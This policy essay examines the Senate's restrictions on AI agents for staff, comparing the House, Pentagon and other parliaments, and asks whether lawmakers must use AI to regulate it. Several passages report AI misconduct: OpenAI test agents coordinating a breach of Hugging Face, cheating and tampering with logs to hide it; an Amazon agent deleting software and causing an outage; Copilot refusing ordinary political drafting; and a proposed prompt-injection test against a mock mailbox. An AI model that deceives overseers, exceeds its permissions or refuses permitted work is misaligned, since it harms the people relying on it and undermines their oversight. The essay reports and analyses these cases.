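Even if agents are safe enough for the Senate, it doesn't follow that security is a pretext. A pretext is a reason someone gives while acting on a different one, and Senate officials could sincerely believe in the risk while being mistaken about it. Good evidence of a pretext would be an internal review that found an agent safe, followed by a refusal on security grounds, but nobody has published anything like that. Kovacevich hedged his claim, saying that security is "often" a pretext at slow agencies and businesses and that he tended to see the Senate's objections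 that way.

Schuman argues that the sergeant at arms would be blamed for approving an agent that leaked a whistleblower's name, but not for refusing one that would have saved aides from spending their weekends reading reports. The sergeant at arms therefore has "an incentive to put the brakes on most things", including tools whose benefits outweigh their risks.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent would save Senate staff 50,000 hours a year, with a 10 percent yearly chance of a leak as bad as losing 100,000 hours of work. The expected loss is 10,000 hours a year, so a neutral manager would approve the agent. An official who would take the blame for a leak but get no credit for the hours saved would refuse it. If the leak were as bad as losing a million hours, the expected loss would be 100,000 hours a year, and the neutral manager would refuse too.

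A refusal alone can't show which of these situations the Senate is in. Comparing the Senate with institutions that hold different data, face different attackers or place the blame on a different person can help.

### The House

The House is the closest comparison because its offices hold the same kinds of drafts, investigative files and constituents' letters, and the same foreign intelligence services would like to read them.

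In spring 2024, the House's Chief Administrative Officer, Catherine Szpindor, blocked Microsoft Copilot on House Windows devices. The House's cybersecurity office thought Copilot might leak data to cloud services the House hadn't approved, according to Engadget's *Microsoft Copilot has reportedly been blocked on all Congress-owned devices*. Szpindor's office planned to evaluate the version Microsoft was preparing for governments. About 18 months later, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that 6,000 House staff would get Copilot in a one-year pilot, according to FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall*.

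The reversal fits Schuman's explanation about as well as it fits the committee's. The security objection looks sincere, because the office named a specific fault and changed its mind after Microsoft offered more protection. But the politics had changed too. The House's rules for the Congress that began in January 2025 called for further use of AI with "appropriate guardrails", according to POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*. An official who approved Copilot could point to that rule, and to the Speaker's support, if something went wrong.

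The House also spreads responsibility for approving AI tools. Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* reports that, under the House's September 2024 policy, the administrative officer reviews a tool for particular uses and the Committee on House Administration then decides whether to approve it. Elected members therefore share the blame if an approved tool leaks data. It isn't clear that any senator had to approve the Senate's three chat tools.

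The House has approved more AI tools than the Senate, most notably Claude, but its rules on using them are stricter in some ways. House staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions, but they need a manager's approval to use it to draft letters to constituents or talking points for a member, according to The Spokesman-Review. Current House guidance also forbids staff from using AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation, The Washington Post reported. So the House's experience with Claude isn't good evidence that Claude would be safe to use with an unpublished Senate bill.

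Claude doesn't seem to be widely used in the House either. POPVOX identified about $13,400 of House spending on Anthropic's products between January 2025 and March 2026, less than a tenth of the AI spending it found.

About half of the 6,000 Copilot licenses were in use when the Post reported on them in August 2026, although the House has extended the deal. One reason for the low use may be that Copilot refuses political requests. A staffer showed the Post a reply in which Copilot declined to write anything critical of parties or politicians, and writing such criticism is a large part of a press secretary's job. The filter may protect the House from embarrassment, but it doesn't protect data. It isn't clear whether the House asked for the filter or Microsoft built it in for its own reasons.

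The unused licenses slightly weaken Schuman's argument, because refusing a tool does less harm if many of the staff who could have it don't want it. But agents might be more popular than a chatbot that won't criticize the other party.

The House may have given Copilot more access to email than the Senate has. The version the House bought can connect to a user's email and stored files, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). House technical staff began testing it in June 2025, the same month that researchers disclosed the EchoLeak flaw in that product. If the House turned the connection on, it accepted a risk that the Senate's access rule appears to exclude, even though both chambers face the same enemies. But Johnson called the product "Copilot chat", which is usually the name of the basic version, and no public document seems to confirm how the House set it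 up.

A Copilot that only answers questions isn't an agent in the sense that Cowork is, even if it's connected to email. The House doesn't seem to have approved any such agent. Wilson wrote in spring 2026 that neither chamber had, and in June she told Tews that the House's approved tools were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The House staffer who spoke to McDaniel in September didn't mention agents. The two chambers could therefore have the same policy on agents, even though the blame differs and the House's list of approved tools is longer.

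The House isn't quick to approve ordinary tools either. POPVOX Foundation built a simple chatbot to help new staff and interns, and a congressional sponsor submitted it for approval in February 2025. The House had neither approved nor refused it by 17 December, according to Wilson's (2025) *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration’s Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation*. The foundation has a stake in that case, though Wilson said members had reported similar delays with other tools.

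In March 2026 Wilson told House appropriators that every product goes through the same House assessment regardless of its risk, so easy cases wait behind hard ones. Authorizations can take more than a year, and some submissions never get a formal answer. This is a simpler explanation than pretext or fear of blame, since a queue like that would delay agents whatever the reviewers' motives. The Senate, which had more than 40 reviews in progress in April, could have the same problem.

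### The Pentagon

The Defense Department has moved much faster than Congress. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial AI models. In March 2026 it added Agent Designer, a tool that builds an agent from a plain-language description. Personnel made more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

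Most of the agents are probably less important than that number suggests. Personnel had run about 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, or about 11 per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. A Pentagon official put the current rate at about 180,000 sessions a week, but the totals imply an average of at least 220,000, so some people may have tried the tool and lost interest.

The Pentagon's announcement called the agents "custom AI assistants", DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March. They can do multistep tasks and draw on various data sources. Popular ones draft reports on lessons learned, or estimates of what an operation would require, for a person to review. The agents are authorized for unclassified work, and the announcement gave an example involving controlled unclassified information, government information that isn't secret but still needs protection. Breaking Defense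 did not report whether any of the agents can read its user's mailbox, the permission that matters most for the Senate.

Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an AI agent his team built with soldiers at Fort Campbell cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He said another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the head of the team that built the agents, and neither reflects how often the agents made mistakes.

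There seem to be no public reports of a leak through a GenAI.mil agent. Army Cyber Command develops its own agents for defending networks, and its commander said in October that none of them "have strayed", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. But those agents started in a sandbox, and people check their work. An aide who builds an agent in an afternoon is unlikely to supervise it as closely.

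The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, partly because the military has good reasons to keep a leak quiet. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April, according to a Military Times article on a federal audit, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The article isn't specifically about GenAI.mil, but an understaffed office is less likely to notice a problem there.

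By September, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 of them used it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was considering a different way to integrate agents. He cited concern about a shortage of computing power rather than security.

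The Pentagon and the Senate face the same adversaries, since any intelligence service that wants a senator's email would also want the military's. The two institutions' data is less similar. Most of the AI agents that Pentagon officials describe work on internal documents, while a Senate inbox is full of messages from strangers, any of which could contain hidden instructions.

The biggest difference is which decision officials have to justify. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed personnel to use AI, and a senior AI official in the department said he was on "team 'Go Fast'". DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the department had also lost staff and that a Pentagon official said the pressure wouldn't go away. A Pentagon official who blocked an AI agent would have to justify the delay to superiors who want speed, while the Senate's sergeant at arms mostly has to worry about justifying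 an approval.

The best evidence for Schuman's explanation is that the Pentagon, a huge institution with the same enemies as the Senate, approved AI agents quickly once its leaders wanted them. But this doesn't show that the Senate is too cautious, because the Pentagon may be reckless.

Unlike the Pentagon, the Senate also keeps two parties' secrets on a network run by an officer whom the majority nominates. If a Republican majority's nominee approved a tool that leaked Democratic strategy, Democrats might suspect that the leak was deliberate. Schuman reminded McDaniel that the Senate "is a political institution", which is a good reason to expect its officers to be more careful than a general's staff.

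### Civilian agencies and other parliaments

Some civilian agencies hold data more like the Senate's. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has begun using AI agents from the software company Salesforce in several divisions, including the Taxpayer Advocate Service. That service helps people stuck in disputes with the IRS, much as Senate aides help constituents. If its AI agents can read taxpayers' letters and act on them, they would be a very good comparison for the Senate, but Axios didn't describe their permissions. The IRS had lost a quarter of its workforce that year, so its managers had a strong reason to accept some risk.

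An agency can also adopt AI quickly by skipping the checks. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 AI uses had no authorization to operate, according to Executive Gov. Not all of these were agents, and the lack of an authorization doesn't mean that anything leaked. But the Senate's seeming slow compared with an agency that didn't follow its own rules isn't evidence that the Senate's security concerns are a pretext.

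Parliaments have been much slower with agents than the Pentagon. Wilson's statement in spring 2026 covered all parliamentary institutions, including the European and UK Parliaments, though she didn't describe the rules of either. One foundation can't easily rule out an approval in every parliament in the world. The statement is also old for such a new kind of product, and some parliament may have approved an agent since.

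Several parliaments use AI in narrower ways. The European Parliament has a chatbot called Archibot that runs on Claude and lets anyone search more than two million legislative documents. Estonia's parliament began a pilot in late 2023 to develop two search assistants for its members and staff, using OpenAI's technology. These tools answer questions about official documents, so a thief would gain far less from them than from a mailbox. Claude is absent from the Senate's list, but if it can search public documents for the European Parliament, it is hard to see a security reason to keep it from searching the same kind of documents for the Senate.

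Caution across so many parliaments makes it less likely that the Senate's delay comes from one cautious officer or from American party politics. But it doesn't show whether the delay comes from security risks or from officials' fear of blame. Members of most parliaments get letters from strangers and negotiate in private, so they face similar attacks, and the officials who run their computers are probably also more afraid of a leak than of slower work.

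### Whether companies use agents "successfully"

Kovacevich's argument depends on the claim that companies use agents "successfully", and McDaniel's story contains no evidence for that claim. Success could mean that agents save companies time and that companies keep paying for them. But the Senate objects to the risk of leaks and unwanted actions, and an agent that saves a company a lot of time can still occasionally do something terrible.

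Amazon may be an example. One of its agents, Kiro, reportedly tried to upgrade some software by deleting it and starting again, which it could do without a person's permission. This caused a 13-hour outage, according to Breaking Defense, which credits the story to the Financial Times. A senator couldn't reverse the leak of a name the way Amazon could restore its service.

A few bad cases don't refute Kovacevich, since any popular technology will have some. Both he and his critics need a failure rate, such as the share of companies that had a leak within a year of connecting agents to their employees' email. Nobody seems to have published this, and companies have little reason to volunteer it. Some wouldn't know they had a leak, because an agent that forwards a file to an attacker may look like an employee doing ordinary work.

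A week after McDaniel's story, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that agents do so much, so quickly, that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on other AI systems to watch them. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents. The hearing was partly about the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI failed to contain its own agents, even though it knows them better than any customer does.

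Kovacevich has a stronger argument about the data. Banks and hospitals hold records at least as private as most of what a Senate mailbox contains, and they face serious criminals, though fewer of them are targets for foreign spies. But a company's managers benefit from the hours an agent saves and bear much of the damage when it fails, so they have a reason to weigh the benefit against the risk. The sergeant at arms benefits very little from the hours saved. If companies approve agents and the Senate doesn't, this difference could explain it without anyone lying about security.

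### Reviews that match the risk

Security is a good enough reason to keep agents out of Senate mailboxes for now, even if fear of blame is also part of the motive. But it is a poor reason to withhold an agent that can open only published reports and cannot send anything. Schuman's explanation or a slow queue seems more likely to explain that delay than a real security problem.

Wilson asked House appropriators for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and match the length of each review to the risk. Minor updates to approved products, and tools with a good record in similar governments, would get a quick review. Tools that need sensitive data about members or constituents would still get a full one. An update that lets a product read or do something new, such as the one that added Work to ChatGPT Enterprise, shouldn't qualify for a quick review. The Senate hasn't said whether its Tier 1 reviews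 are shorter than its Tier 2 reviews.

A review also has to consider what an agent could work out from the data it combines. MeriTalk reported a military example from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom. In his example, an AI system reads maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, all properly protected, and infers which units are least ready to fight. In a Senate office, an agent might be able to predict a vote from the senator's calendar, a list of recent callers and three draft amendments, though each could look fairly harmless to a reviewer who examined it separately.

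The sergeant at arms could base the criteria on existing work. In May 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published guidance on adopting agents that covers four main categories of risk, according to IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). House Republicans have since introduced the AI INSIGHT Act, which covers agents on the networks of civilian agencies. Its sponsor said agencies would be able to see which agents they have, give each one only the access its job requires, monitor what it does and shut it off, according to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill wouldn't bind the Senate's network, and it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. Hemingway's office could still make the same four abilities conditions for approving an agent.

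Army Cyber Command's method might suit the Senate too. The Command treats each agent like a new employee, with very little permission at first, and plans to loosen the limits gradually. A Senate agent could start with published reports and get access to an office's internal drafts only after several months without trouble. The sergeant at arms would also risk less blame, because an early failure would probably be small.

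The Pentagon is trying to speed up its reviews with a pilot in which AI agents do part of the work of authorizing software, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Agents could save reviewers a lot of typing, but it would be unwise to let one decide whether another agent is safe.

The easiest change would be to set a deadline and require a written reason for every refusal. A company that knew which test its agent had failed could fix the fault, as Microsoft had a chance to do after the House blocked Copilot. Written reasons would also help to settle whether security is a pretext. If the sergeant at arms refused an agent that can't send data anywhere and couldn't name a specific fault, Kovacevich's suspicion would be much more plausible. The reasons could stay inside the Senate if publishing them would help attackers.

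### Senate leaders and the new majority

Schuman told McDaniel that Senate leaders could speed things up if they wanted to. Their senior staff could tell the sergeant at arms that they saw value in a tool and wanted a quicker decision, and the office would probably respond. A request like that would also move some of the blame to the leaders, who in Schuman's account don't currently share it.

This would be a useful test. If the office approved a narrow agent within weeks and without much new security work, the main obstacle was probably fear of blame. If it instead listed specific faults, the main obstacle was security. But leaders can also push a bad product through, since an officer who needs their support may not want to tell them about its faults.

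The leaders who could make such a request are about to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 from January 2027, and that they re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December. His re-election doesn't settle who will lead the Rules Committee, or whether the new majority will replace Hemingway as sergeant at arms. A successor could take over her planned review of agents before it is finished.

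Democrats may want to move faster, since many of their senators already use chatbots. But a new sergeant at arms would have to learn the job first, and might not want to start by approving the riskiest kind of software the office has reviewed. Senator Moreno, who hoped to connect outside systems in 2027, will be in the minority.

The new majority also plans to investigate the AI industry. Likely subjects include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. If a committee investigated OpenAI while its aides used an OpenAI agent, OpenAI's servers would process the committee's notes, witness list and draft questions. A contract could forbid the company from looking at them, but witnesses might not trust it. Few of Kovacevich's Fortune 500 firms would share this security concern. The committee could avoid the problem by using another company's agent for that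 investigation, or a model on the Senate's own computers, but the Senate would have to approve one first.

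## Whether lawmakers need to use AI in order to regulate it

The senators who may investigate AI companies also write the laws those companies would have to follow. Adam Kovacevich complained to McDaniel that many lawmakers are writing rules for a technology they have "never even used". He seems to argue that lawmakers must accurately understand AI's benefits as well as its harms to write good rules, and that people gain this understanding by using AI. By this argument, lawmakers who don't use it will see only the harms and write bills that are "all brakes and no steering wheel". McDaniel also reports that Senate staff can't use the advanced tools under debate.

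### The heroin comparison

McDaniel set this argument against a remark by an unnamed senior Democrat, who told Axios that people don't need to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) identifies the speaker as Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Pallone told Axios he didn't think he had ever used AI, and a spokesperson later sent the heroin line in a statement. He sits in the House, so the Senate's restriction doesn't explain his lack of experience.

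Kovacevich accepted Pallone's point but replied that nobody thinks heroin has "an upside to be preserved". This is a fair answer, because Pallone's line is only about whether to regulate AI, not how.

But many dangerous drugs have benefits too. Doctors give patients morphine, a close chemical relative of heroin, and British doctors prescribe heroin itself for severe pain under the name diamorphine. The officials who regulate these drugs use clinical trials and death records to weigh pain relief against addiction and overdose. Taking the drugs would teach them very little about how many patients become addicted. Kovacevich is right that lawmakers need to know about AI's benefits, but that doesn't mean they have to use AI to learn about them.

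### Who in the Senate lacks experience

More than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Otterbein and her colleagues that they had never or rarely used AI. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". James Risch, who chairs Foreign Relations, doesn't use it personally either. Both senators could already use an approved chatbot, so the Senate's rules aren't the reason they don't, and approving Claude Code wouldn't change their habits.

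Other senators use AI constantly. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who is 74, said he uses it "for everything" and couldn't believe that any senator didn't.

Aides' experience with AI probably matters more than senators', since aides do most of the research and drafting. Many aides already use chatbots. They lack agents that can work with Senate data, but that is a much smaller gap in experience than never having used AI.

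Limited experience with AI can also mislead lawmakers. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia said the only AI use he really knows is summarizing email chains, which the tool often gets wrong. Jeff Merkley of Oregon told Bobic and Larreal about exchanging perhaps three sentences with a voice assistant years ago, which "freaked me out". Neither senator would have learned much from these experiences about modern agents that can work for hours on their own. Someone who knows only an unreliable email summarizer could easily dismiss a warning about agents that break into companies.

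This is a good reason to let aides try current agents. It isn't a reason to connect those agents to a senator's mailbox.

### Which rules need which knowledge

The main AI bills before the Senate in September 2026 would do very different things. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make companies submit advanced AI to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release, or pay $1 million a day, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The AI LEAD Act, from Richard Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers as they would the maker of a faulty product. The GUARD Act would require chatbots to check users' ages, and Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large online platforms to let a person's agent act for them, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative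 Tracker* (2026). Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require tests before release and set up voluntary incident reports, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026). John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were still revising a 2023 safety bill, and Bernie Sanders planned to propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

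A person can know what an AI tool is like to use without knowing how it works, and can know both without knowing how it affects a whole country. Kovacevich argues as if these were one kind of knowledge, but how much of each lawmakers need depends on the bill.

Using agents would help most with Warner's AI AGENT Act. An aide who has connected an agent to a calendar and a shopping account knows what the permission requests look like and how soon people start approving them without reading, which would be useful for deciding what a platform must let an agent do. Using chatbots would also help with disclosure rules. One House bill would make chatbots remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to AI. Anyone who has spent an evening with a chatbot could guess whether a child would notice the reminder.

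The Hawley-Blumenthal bill depends more on how AI systems work. The two senators have to decide whether testing a model before release is enough, given that some models behave differently in situations that look like tests. An aide could use Claude every day and still not learn the answer.

Using AI teaches lawmakers least about its effects on society. An aide who sees an AI agent finish a week's work in an hour learns that AI can do the work, but not whether employers will cut jobs or give people more to do. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, another Senate bill, would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI. Senators would learn far more about jobs from those reports than from using AI themselves.

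Lawmakers need to know less about AI to write liability rules, because companies choose the safeguards and pay if those safeguards fail. Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and his liability plan doesn't depend on the answer. Lawmakers would still need to know roughly what AI is good for, since heavy liability could keep useful products off the market.

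There is little sign that experience with AI makes lawmakers want weaker powers to stop it. In early 2023 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the only member of Congress with a master's degree in AI, according to The Seattle Times' *As AI booms, lawmakers struggle to understand the technology*. He now sponsors the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The bill would also limit new state rules on the same risks. One unusually well-informed member proves very little, but his sponsorship is some evidence against the idea that only people ignorant of AI want strong powers to stop it.

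### Aviation, medicines and finance

Aviation is the best comparison for Kovacevich's argument, because the Federal Aviation Administration's test pilots fly new types of aircraft before the agency approves them. However, members of Congress vote on aviation laws without flying the planes. The test pilots also follow a test plan and know what a fault looks like, whereas an aide who uses Cowork to tidy a folder is more like a passenger, who learns what the flight is like but very little about how the plane works.

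Personal experience with a medicine can be misleading, since a patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered anyway. Congress dealt with this in 1962 by making manufacturers prove through controlled studies that their drugs work. Lawmakers needed to know what good evidence looks like and to give an agency the power to demand it, but they didn't need to know which drugs worked.

Finance is a better comparison for AI's effects across society. Many members of Congress had mortgages before the 2008 crisis, but they couldn't have learned from their own mortgages what would happen when banks packaged and sold millions of risky ones. Congress later required stress tests, which estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession.

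All three comparisons favor testing and expertise over personal use. They are imperfect, though, because regulators in these fields can demand evidence from companies, and no federal agency seems to have the same power over advanced AI models. Until one does, senators have to rely more on their own judgment, so familiarity with the products is more useful to them.

### Learning without Senate data

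An aide can learn most of what it is like to use an agent without giving it access to Senate data. The easiest way is to try one through a personal account on a folder of published reports. A company demonstration is also safe but less informative, because the company picks a task it knows the agent can do.

A mock office would be better than either option. A committee could fill a mailbox with messages from invented constituents and colleagues, include a fake whistleblower's file and some published bills, and run an agent on a laptop that never connects to the Senate network. Aides could then send an email that tries to trick the agent into forwarding the file, and see whether it does. They could also turn off the prompts that ask for approval before the agent acts, to see what changes. The test wouldn't expose Senate data, which is the usual objection, but the committee should still check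 with the sergeant at arms first.

Aides who tried an agent on invented letters for an afternoon would not learn some things they would learn from using it on real work for six months, such as where it saves time and when they have stopped checking it. But that knowledge is mostly about how the Senate should use agents, and an aide could draft a bill on testing AI before release without it.

### Surveys of AI use and attitudes

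If using AI gives people a more balanced view, users and non-users would probably want different rules. The available surveys offer only indirect evidence, and none tests whether AI use changes the views of members of Congress or their staff.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether AI needs regulation. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, as were people who saw it as a high risk. But knowing about AI isn't the same as using it, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

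*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) points the other way on a much narrower question. Members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI systems that have experiences of their own, and more likely to think such systems would treat people well. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or people who trust AI use it more. A question about conscious machines is also very different from one about product liability.

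*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and searched for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules. That awareness didn't lead directly to support for regulation, which depended more on whether people thought the current rules went far enough.

In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), about 77 percent of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and about 70 percent were worried about the risks, so at least about 47 percent must have felt both. Worrying about AI doesn't stop people from seeing its benefits, though Kovacevich is concerned about lawmakers whose "only mental model" of AI is harm.

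*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) comes closest to studying legislators. It surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became popular. Most supported government oversight of AI, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. Officials could try ChatGPT during that time, but they also saw a year of alarming news about AI, so the change may not have come from using it.

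Party may matter more than experience in shaping how members of Congress view AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found their views strikingly partisan.

An experiment could test Kovacevich's claim. Researchers could ask committee aides to volunteer, lend agents to a random half of them, and a month later ask all the volunteers to predict how agents behaved in past tests. It would be good evidence for his claim if the aides with agents predicted better, but not if they only liked AI more, because a more favorable opinion isn't necessarily more accurate.

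### What senators learned on 30 September

On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, a kind of tool that Senate staff can't use. The hearing is a useful case for considering what first-hand use of agents would have added.

METR's Chris Painter described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs.

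No aide could learn this from using Codex, because an aide normally sees one agent, or a few, working on a task the aide chose. The senators learned it because METR had investigated. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) argued that policymakers need this sort of reliable information about what AI systems have done.

The same is true of most of the other testimony. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was partly not English and that people couldn't fully follow. ChatGPT generally shows users a summary of a model's reasoning, so an ordinary user would have missed this. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker tried thousands of passwords and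 failed because the utility had changed its default ones. Senators could act on that lesson about passwords without using a chatbot.

Some of the best questions drew on knowledge of subjects other than AI products. Several senators worried that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. Ruben Gallego of Arizona drew on some knowledge of China when he asked why a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

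First-hand use would have helped senators understand Painter's warning that agents are hard to supervise. A senator who had come back from lunch to find that an agent had completed hundreds of steps would have understood the problem at once, and might have asked what a human supervisor actually looks at.

Experience with AI agents would have helped even more with Hawley's own bill. The day before the hearing, he announced a plan to make companies liable for reckless design of agents and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But it isn't obvious what counts as reckless deployment. It may be reckless to turn off every approval prompt for an agent that sends email, but not for one that edits a folder of reports. An aide who has used those settings would probably draft a better definition.

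The hearing also gives some support to Kovacevich's worry about a one-sided picture. Its title and most of its witnesses focused on danger. Joni Ernst of Iowa mentioned uses in law enforcement and the military, but no witness was there mainly to explain the benefits of agents. Senators who use agents would know some of those benefits from experience, but a second hearing with testimony from a hospital and a small business that rely on agents would be more informative than a senator's own success in using one to book travel.

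The biggest gap was in what the companies had disclosed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the senators that there had been several rogue groups of agents. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, with six days on its premises (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). After a plane crash, by contrast, federal investigators can demand the wreckage, the recorders and the maintenance logs.

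OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley had separately given the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. If OpenAI answers fully, senators will probably learn more from the records than from using its products.

### Depending on the companies

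The opposite worry is that Congress could become less independent by relying on products from the companies it regulates. In a Penta Group survey reported by Axios, 27 percent of federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Congressional staff also use AI to prepare questions for hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so an aide could use ChatGPT to prepare questions for its maker, OpenAI.

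A model could leave out the most damaging question, or give the case against a liability bill more space than the case for it. There seems to be no evidence that the Senate's three approved chat tools do either. Comparing their answers wouldn't be a complete check, because Microsoft, Google and OpenAI could all face lawsuits under the AI LEAD Act and might share a bias. A better check would be to ask each tool about the AI bill and a similar bill on another subject, such as medical devices, then have people compare the answers without knowing which tool wrote them.

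Training is another way to learn about AI. The House began offering its staff AI training in February 2026, and Microsoft delivered it, according to Wilson. Microsoft knows Copilot well, but it has little reason to dwell on Copilot's failures or a competitor's strengths.

This worry is easy to exaggerate. The Senate has written its bills and letters with Microsoft's software for years, and this hasn't stopped senators from attacking technology companies. A chatbot is different because it also suggests what to write, but an aide who uses several sources can correct for a bad suggestion.

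Lawmakers relied on AI companies for information well before they used the companies' chatbots at work. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) cites a person familiar with the companies' dealings with Congress, who worried about members who depend on technical experts and found that people in Washington deferred to Altman. At a 2024 hearing, Blumenthal recalled Altman promising him in his office that safeguards would prevent the dangers (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). He then called on former employees of AI companies to describe what they had seen. OpenAI said it had held "dozens of meetings" with members of Congress in the weeks before the September hearing.

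The certification of Boeing's 737 Max is a warning about this kind of dependence. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work, and two crashes later killed 346 people. The agency had test pilots and plenty of experience with aircraft, but it lacked a full, independent account of one piece of the plane's software.

### Other ways for Congress to learn

Outside testers are currently the most useful source of information, but they also depend on the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help its competitors, which is a reasonable concern. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for this work, but it relies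 on them for model access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Congress could strengthen testers like METR by giving them a legal right to see the evidence and a way to show confidential parts to cleared Senate staff.

Congress also has its own testers. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, the Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, all four had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test used an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models are safer. That may be right, and such tests need repeating as models change. The investigators used AI first-hand, but they followed a plan and wrote a 61-page report, so senators who never use a chatbot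 can learn from their work. The budget cut that House appropriators want for this office could harm Congress's understanding of AI more than the Senate's restriction on agents.

Congress once had an office just for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. It opened in the early 1970s and produced about 750 studies for both parties before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office now does some of this work. Critics complained that the old office's reports took too long, and a two-year study of AI agents would be badly out of date by the time it was published. But many questions in the AI bills change slowly, such as how to share liability between the company that makes an agent and the person who uses it. A revived office could study those questions and publish short notes in between on what new models can do.

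Technical fellows are a quicker source of advice because programs such as TechCongress place scientists and engineers in congressional offices, where an aide can ask them a question the same afternoon. Most fellows leave after about a year. Outside donors usually pay for them, so a fellow may bring a funder's view of AI as well as expertise.

Wilson's proposed Congressional Capacity and Technology Office would start with six staff and $1 million, and would be independent of the companies that sell AI. Its training and office hours for members and committees should reduce the House's reliance on Microsoft's training, but their purpose is to help staff use approved tools with confidence. Staff would get better at using Copilot, but would not necessarily learn whether the Energy Department should test AI models.

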